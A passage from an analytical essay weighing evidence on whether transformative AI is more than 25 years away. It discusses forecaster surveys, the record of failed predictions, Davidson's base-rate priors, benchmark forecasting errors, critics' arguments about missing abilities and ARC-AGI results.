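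The three versions can have different answers. In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. A forecast of the percentage of panelists who choose "rapid" differs from both, because it averages over futures in which nearly everyone or hardly anyone does. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal argues that others probably did too.

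The institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's votes because they can be counted, while a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored objectively. Ezra Karger of the institute added that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what colleagues will say. In titotal's view, a single question can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel, so the institute should ask about both. Karger replied that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point.

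The AGI question of 2026 is better, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. Still, the panel might wrongly agree that AGI exists, and this matters most for the answers of people who think AGI is unlikely. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 3% chance by 2050, and thinks a majority would recognise real AGI 95% of the time but has a 10% chance of declaring AGI when none exists. The panelist's correct answer to the institute's question would be nearly 13%. On the same assumptions, someone whose own estimate is 80% would answer 78%. The design therefore barely changes the answers of people who expect AGI, but it can make someone who holds the strong form of the view appear to hold the moderate form. The tournament's question about Bostrom has the same weakness, except that it relies on one philosopher's judgment instead of a majority's.

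A commenter on titotal's post raised a separate objection to the 2030 question. Even its "slow" scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which the commenter thought had less than a one in 1,000 chance of coming true by then. If the slowest scenario already assumes that much progress, respondents may take it as the baseline and give the faster ones more weight than they would have unprompted. The AGI question doesn't offer a set of scenarios, so this objection doesn't affect the 40%.

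### Forecasters with a special interest in AI

Forecasters on Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 responses. In 2020, the median forecast was 50 years away. Both 2026 dates were two years later than the dates given a year earlier, so the forecasts have not moved earlier with every new model.

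80,000 Hours criticises the site's four-part definition as too strict in one way and too loose in another. The definition requires general robotic skills, which may come later than the ability to do remote work. But it doesn't require long independent projects or original scientific insights, so a machine could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also thinks the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

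Interest in AI seems to go with higher forecasts even among forecasters with excellent records. Samotsvety is a group of very successful forecasters who have studied AI closely. According to Hadshar, in January 2023 they gave a 63% chance that by 2050 a machine would pass a hard conversational test against a strong human opponent. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The gap may partly reflect the different questions and the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts. But 80,000 Hours also notes that people who join Samotsvety tend to think already that AI is important. This could bias the group's forecasts, though its members may also have learned things from studying AI that justify their expectations.

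The poll of 103 researchers that Playtech reports gave even less support to the view that transformative AI is more than 25 years away. Only 3.9% said AGI cannot be built, and only 12.7% thought superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts across a wide range of fields, might take more than 25 years. But 22.3% said AGI already exists, which means many respondents were using a much looser definition of AGI than the institute's panel.

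### Where the strong form finds support

The table compares the main results with the two forms of the forecast. "Neither" means the group gave at least even odds within the window.

| Group and date | Event | Result | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | Median 2042 | Neither |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | Median 2098 | Moderate |
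| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% by 2050 | Moderate |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 45.5% by 2050 | Moderate, narrowly |
| Superforecasters, 2022–23 | AI replaces labour or transforms the world as deeply | 13% by 2070 | Moderate |
| Superforecasters, 2022–23 | World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | Strong |
| Experts, 2022–23 | World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 16% by 2070 | Moderate |
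| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Machine passes a hard conversational test | 63% by 2050 | Neither |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Four-part definition of AGI | Median 2033 | Neither |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 | Moderate, narrowly |

Even on the full automation of labour, AI researchers do not go as far as the strong form of the forecast. In the 2023 survey they gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 20% chance by 2079, so their figure for 2051 must lie between 10% and 20%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a similar event a 0.4% chance by 2043, one twenty-fifth of the researchers' estimate for 2037.

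The superforecasters' growth forecasts were inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second period contains the first, so its probability cannot be lower. The experts' medians had the same fault, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The institute had labelled the event "transformative AI" in the 2070 question but had asked only about world output in the 2100 question, and the label may have raised people's estimates. The contradiction matters little for superforecasters, because both answers are a few percent, and 34 of them had given 2.75% by 2100 in the tournament, where accuracy counted. A consistent forecaster would have to give an even lower probability to explosive growth of 30% a year.

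A low chance of such growth is compatible with a much higher chance of transformative AI. The industrial revolution changed the world over generations without the world economy ever growing by 15% in a year, and AI could do something similar. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance, more than three times as high, when asked about a profound transformation of any kind. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel, who may be different people, gave a nearly one-in-three chance that AI would have an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040.

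## Does the record of past predictions favour the skeptics?

From the 1950s to the 2010s, prominent AI researchers repeatedly predicted human-level machines by dates that passed without them. Forecasters in the 2020s have more often made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. The older failures are a good reason to distrust confident early dates, and a simple calculation from them puts the chance of AGI by 2051 well below one half. But they can't by themselves support the strong form of the forecast, which puts that chance at a few percent, unless one was already very pessimistic about the prospects for AGI before AI research began.

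### Dates that came and went

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Five years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists both among more than a dozen failed predictions.

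Two of its later examples concern particular jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists practising in the United States has since grown. In 2015 Chris Urmson said his team at Google's self-driving car project was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. By 2020 the project, renamed Waymo, offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix.

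Simon, Minsky and Hinton knew more about AI than almost anyone, saw real progress and wrongly concluded that the rest would follow soon. Skeptics argue that the heads of today's AI companies may be making the same mistake. The argument from failed predictions was already familiar when Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy.

These failures support different claims, however. Simon and Minsky were wrong about what machines would be able to do. Hinton's forecast was also about ability, but the archive counts it as wrong mainly because hospitals still employ radiologists. A hospital might keep its radiologists even if software read scans better than they did, so the growing number of radiologists is better evidence that the economy changes slowly than that AI lacks the ability.

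We also can't infer from a missed date how much longer the wait will be. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until Deep Blue won in 1997. If Simon's twenty years for machines that can do any work stretched by the same factor, they would end in 2043, well inside the 25-year window. The example shows that early predictions can be badly wrong without the true date being far away, though one board game is no basis for a forecast of AGI. The archive is one-sided as well. Its failed entries from 1958 to 2017 are all predictions that something would happen, so they don't show how often people wrongly predicted that AI would not do something.

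### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Their database held 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert answer for a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligent AI or for AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

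Of the 95 predictions, 34 (about 36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasters were making the same mistakes. A date about twenty years away is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough that nobody can check it during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

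The paper's most quoted result, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had apparently used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Brooks and Kurzweil, among others, had therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by group:

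| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the cluster comes mostly from futurists and from people working specifically on AGI. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to choose a date more than 75 years away. The database also gives a survey the same weight as one person's remark, so it mainly records the views of people who chose to publish a date, and they may have been the most excited.

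The suspicion that forecasters pick convenient dates applies to long timelines too. Someone who says transformative AI is more than 25 years away is even less likely to be proved wrong in mid-career than someone who says it is 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain of any AI timeline, which is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that AI won't transform the world by 2051.

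### What seventy years of failure are worth

A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of similar cases, and forecasters often use one as a starting estimate. AGI has never been built, so a base rate for it is hard to find. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a conference at Dartmouth founded the field. Each year this person learns only how much AI research took place and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

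The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the estimated chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). There have been 70 failures since 1956, so the chance for the coming year is 1/72 and the chance of another failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 72/73, and so on. Over 25 years most of the terms cancel:

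P(no AGI in 25 years) = 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 95/96 = 71/96

The chance of AGI within 25 years is therefore 25/96, or about 26%. That is easily low enough to support the moderate form of the forecast, but far too high to support the strong form.

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is much too optimistic. According to the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the first year's chance, which can be written as 1/*F*. With his preferred setting for how quickly failure should change the estimate, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures is:

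P(AGI in *m* years) = *m* / (*F* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *F* to 2 reproduces Laplace's answer. Davidson's central choice of 300 gives 25/(300 + 70 + 25 − 1) = 25/394, or about 6%. If failures counted more heavily, at the other end of the range he considers reasonable, the result would be about 5%.

The table applies the formula to a range of starting assumptions, both for someone in 1956 looking 25 years ahead and for someone today.

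| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance within 25 years, seen from 1956 | Chance within 25 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 26% |
| 1 in 50 | 34% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 in 300 | 8% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the forecast of someone who began as an extreme optimist, but hardly change the forecast of someone who thought from the start that AGI would be very hard, because that person expected the failures anyway. To arrive at 2.3%, a forecaster must start with a chance of 1 in 1,000, which in this model means expecting in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take 999 years. The low figure comes almost entirely from that expectation, which needs a justification other than the failure of Simon's and Minsky's predictions.

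Davidson based his 1 in 300 a year on four comparisons, all of which he considers weak. He considers the most relevant to be with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years. AI research will be that old in 2031. Because the list leaves out failed efforts, he treated a 25% chance of success within a century as a conservative estimate, which corresponds to 1 in 300 a year. Mathematicians resolve famous conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, which suggests a higher figure.

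Davidson's other two comparisons set upper limits. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that the chance of AGI in the first year should be below about 1 in 130. And if scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, giving each a high yearly chance would mean expecting implausibly many breakthroughs per decade, so he puts the limit there at 1 in 100. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a 2% to 13% chance of AGI in the next 25 years, and he says others could reasonably choose quite different numbers based on the evidence.

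Some readers reject the whole approach. A commenter on a forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the report, argued that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", and that a probability for one would have no bearing on later trials. Davidson defends the trials as a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI might take, which doesn't require them to be real. When he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps instead, the yearly chances after a few decades were within a factor of two of those from the original model. That difference still matters here, because it could turn 6% into 3% or 12%.

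### Counting effort instead of years

Researchers do far more work on AI in a year now than they did in 1960, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, rather than each calendar year, as one trial. He assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year and AI research by about 11%, a figure he took from the growth in published papers. This raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, the year he focused on, from 4% to 8%.

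A rough version of the same adjustment gives about a 12% chance of AGI by 2051. At those growth rates, each calendar year counts as about two and a half years of typical progress, so the 70 years of failure become about 174 and the next 25 years become about 62. Starting from 1 in 300, the calculation is then 62/(299 + 174 + 62). This assumes that AI research keeps growing at 11% a year until 2051, which would make it nearly 14 times as large as it is now.

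Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose to 15% when he counted increases in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Computation had grown much faster than the number of researchers, so this method counts many more trials in the near future. The result depends heavily on spending. With a starting chance of 1 in 300 and one plausible exchange rate between computation and research, he got 7% if the largest system in 2036 cost $100 million to train and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Calculations of this kind gave him a central estimate of about 10%. Comparisons with the human brain and evolution raised it to 15%, mainly because they suggest starting the count much later.

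Counting from a later year also weakens the argument from failed optimism. Davidson estimates that computers with roughly the power of a human brain first became affordable in about 2000. If AGI needs that much power, the failures of the 1960s and 1970s show only that Simon and Minsky had inadequate machines. However, for someone who initially gives AGI a 1 in 300 chance per year, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the early failures hadn't lowered it much.

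Davidson combined the three ways of counting, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts his figure for 2050 at about 11%. Even his most optimistic assumptions give only 35% by 2100, so a forecaster who relies on this method alone should accept the moderate form. But few people should rely on it alone, because it leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so the omission may now make those estimates too low.

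### Forecasters who expected too little

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scores forecasts on 38 of the questions from its 2022 tournament. Three were about AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and one was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities forecasters had assigned to what happened.

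| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Any one of these could have been bad luck, since events that good forecasters give a 9% chance should sometimes happen. But AI did better than expected on all three benchmarks and at the Olympiad.

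The institute's newer panel repeated the mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3 of them, so the improvement was smaller than it looks.

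Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were also too cautious, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

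The largest miss was in research mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 AI appeared to solve one, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast in 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

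Todd has an interest in the outcome because his article defends a position he had already taken. Also, 18 months is a short period. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new. Anyone who now relies on the faster trend could make the opposite mistake and overestimate future progress if it slows.

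Over longer periods the record is more balanced. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, asked researchers about 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at their answers and judged the overall pace they had expected to be "just right". Levermore (2023) also checked the survey and found that AI had advanced faster than researchers expected at writing text and code but more slowly at games and robotics. The slow progress in robotics fits Brooks's predictions.

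### From test scores to a transformed world

People who expected a long wait for transformative AI because they expected AI to improve slowly should revise their timelines if their benchmark forecasts were wrong. How much they should revise them depends on how well skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting transformative AI. On each of the tournament's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so it is safer to treat them as a single piece of evidence that favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

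The experts gave a 45.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the other group gave 20.5%. The average is 33%. Giving the experts' forecast three times the weight raises it to 39%, which still supports the moderate form. Both groups underestimated progress, so the right figure may be higher than either forecast, but the benchmark results alone aren't enough to establish that.

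Lessons from short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones at all. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on its short-term questions and their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants were too pessimistic about software but far too optimistic about equipment that companies had to build and pay for, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. An economy transformed by AI would need a great deal of both software and equipment.

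Forecasters can also agree about how AI will score on benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers 421 people who forecast 2025 results, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more, and they greatly underestimated only the result on a cybersecurity test. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. One reason is that people like Erdil can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for HLMI, because they think benchmark scores are a poor guide to useful work. A test of AI research, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real research involves huge bodies of code and many simultaneous tasks. Erdil never denied that AI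 would reach high scores, so those scores don't refute his view.

Revenue is harder for him to dismiss, because customers pay for AI that they find useful. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters then expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, which the two companies passed by July. Even $100 billion, however, is less than 0.1% of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion a year.

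On broader measures, forecasters have been right or have expected too much. Epoch AI's 421 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy in 2023 found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably continue as normal "for a while". These correct forecasts don't favour either side, since people with short timelines made them too.

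Nobody has a good record of forecasts over 25 years that could settle the matter. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely came with probabilities. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The superforecasters will have made another large error if he does, but will gain very little on the experts if he doesn't, since the experts thought that outcome 91% likely.

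## Do current AI systems lack something that will take decades to find?

Today's AI systems probably lack some abilities that AGI would need. Critics of current methods have good evidence for several of these gaps but much less evidence about how long they will last. On tests that researchers designed to expose one gap, AI systems went from near zero to high scores in under two years. Researchers have struggled with another gap, the inability to keep learning after training, since the 1980s. Most of the critics argue only that current methods won't lead to AGI, but a few argue that no technique will.

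### Four disputed abilities

People learn from far less data than machines do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much text.

François Chollet built his criticism around this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that high skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking account of what it already knew, how much practice it had and how hard the tasks were. *ARC-AGI*, a page from the ARC Prize foundation, which runs his tests, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. One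 way to look for this gap is to give people and machines the same unfamiliar task and count the examples each needs. The result depends on what counts as practice. A finished language model can often pick up a task from two or three examples in its prompt, which looks efficient unless one includes the trillions of tokens it was trained on.

Developers also freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. The model can consult notes or earlier parts of a conversation, but it doesn't get better at a job over months as a new employee would. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a Turing Award winner, considers this a basic flaw. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that training mainly on human data will not take AI far beyond what people already know, and that future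 systems should keep learning from the results of their own actions. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton added that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the outside world, so they have no standard for judging whether an action was right. Developers now reward language models for solving problems with checkable answers, which partly answers this objection, but the models still stop learning when training ends.

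One way to test for this gap is to give a system a long series of tasks and see whether it keeps learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, did this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They trained a neural network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. The network kept its ability to learn when the researchers continually reset a small share of its least useful units. But they showed this in a small image classifier, which is much simpler than a large language model that has to learn while in use.

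The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and badly on unfamiliar ones. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. A person would have seen that the rule was to repeat the input. Marcus applied the same criticism to modern systems in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), and in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

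Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems can be hard to interpret. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Accuracy collapsed once there were enough discs, even when the prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle. But *n* discs take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs, and the models had to write out every move. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models did much better when they could answer with a short program. Marcus could welcome this result, since a neural network that writes programs resembles the hybrid he recommends, but that would also mean developers have already found part of the missing idea.

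LeCun says language models lack a world model, which would predict how the physical world responds to an action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because the teenager already knows how objects move and can foresee the result of turning too late without trying it. He proposed a system that would learn such a model largely by watching, and plan by searching for the actions with the best predicted results. The model would predict abstract features of a scene, such as where a car will be, instead of every pixel.

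Having robots work in unfamiliar homes would be a natural test of this ability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but a factory line is much more predictable than an unfamiliar home.

In lectures since 2023, LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a language model produces text one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of spoiling the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. For *e* = 0.1%, the probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula holds only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often reach correct answers after chains of thought thousands of tokens long, which suggests that they recover from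 many mistakes.

### The AAAI survey

Many AI researchers share these doubts. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for the field, included a survey in its report on the future of AI research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 475 people responded, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The society's panel of 24 experienced researchers found gaps much like those the critics describe. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists them as long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and an understanding of physical reality.

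The survey supports the claim about current methods, but its question did not include a date. The October 2026 poll of 103 researchers suggests that some who think AGI needs a breakthrough expect it soon.

"Current approaches" have also changed since the survey. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as the first reasoning models appeared. ARC Prize (2025) later called reasoning systems a technology on a par with the invention of large language models, though it still thought AGI would need new ideas. Reasoning may therefore have been one of the ideas that respondents thought were missing.

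### Arguments that AGI is impossible

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a proof that training a machine on examples of human behaviour cannot, in practice, create human-like intelligence. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many examples as she likes of how humans respond to situations. She only has to find a program of limited size whose responses are human-like noticeably more often than chance.

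They show that a fast method for this task would also give a fast way to decide whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. Mathematicians had already proved that problem very hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe no fast method can solve every case of such a problem. If they are right, the engineer has no fast method either, and the computation she needs grows explosively as the situations become more complex.

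The proof's weakness is that it concerns methods that must work for every possible pattern of behaviour. Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that human behaviour has a particular structure, which a particular learning method may suit. A problem that is intractable in the worst case can also be solvable in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three neurons is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now train networks with billions of connections. And a machine can do human work without behaving like a person.

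Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more broadly in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible by any method. They reason that a computer can run only what someone can express mathematically, so AGI would need an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence. In their view, no mathematics can model the mind and brain well enough to reproduce what they do, because the two form a complex system whose parts keep changing how they interact and whose behaviour never settles into a stable statistical pattern.

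It is doubtful that building an intelligent machine requires a model of human intelligence. Engineers built aeroplanes without an adequate model of a bird, and machine learning produces programs for tasks that nobody could have written down in equations. Landgrebe and Smith answer that machine learning works only where new situations resemble the training data, and that human life constantly produces situations that don't.

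Landgrebe and Smith's standard example of what machines can't master is conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. This result weakens Landgrebe and Smith's case but doesn't refute it, because they set a higher standard, mastery of human conversation in its full variety.

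A forecaster must be nearly certain that an impossibility argument is right for it to support the strong form of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise give AGI a 60% chance by 2051. If they think the argument has a 20% chance of being right, their estimate falls only to 48%. They would have to be 95% sure the argument is right for their estimate to fall to 3%.

### ARC-AGI as a test of one gap

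Chollet created ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system learns from a few examples of a problem that its developers could not have anticipated. Each task in the first two versions shows several pairs of coloured grids, in which one hidden rule, such as filling in each closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The tasks rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing a lot of facts helps little.

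For years the results supported him. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winning score in 2020 was 20% and that the best scores were still only around 34% in early 2024, although developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. A new way of training and using the models had largely closed the gap that remained after scaling alone.

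When version 2 came out in March 2025, scores fell back almost to zero. ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for plain language models and single digits for reasoning systems, although at least two people had solved each task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest reached 24%. They consider the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to each task, the main development of 2025.

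In December 2026, four teams passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to her project's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

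ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games, and the test measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1%.

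Scores on version 3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize introduced the adapter results after OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal reports the last three rows of the table.

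| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

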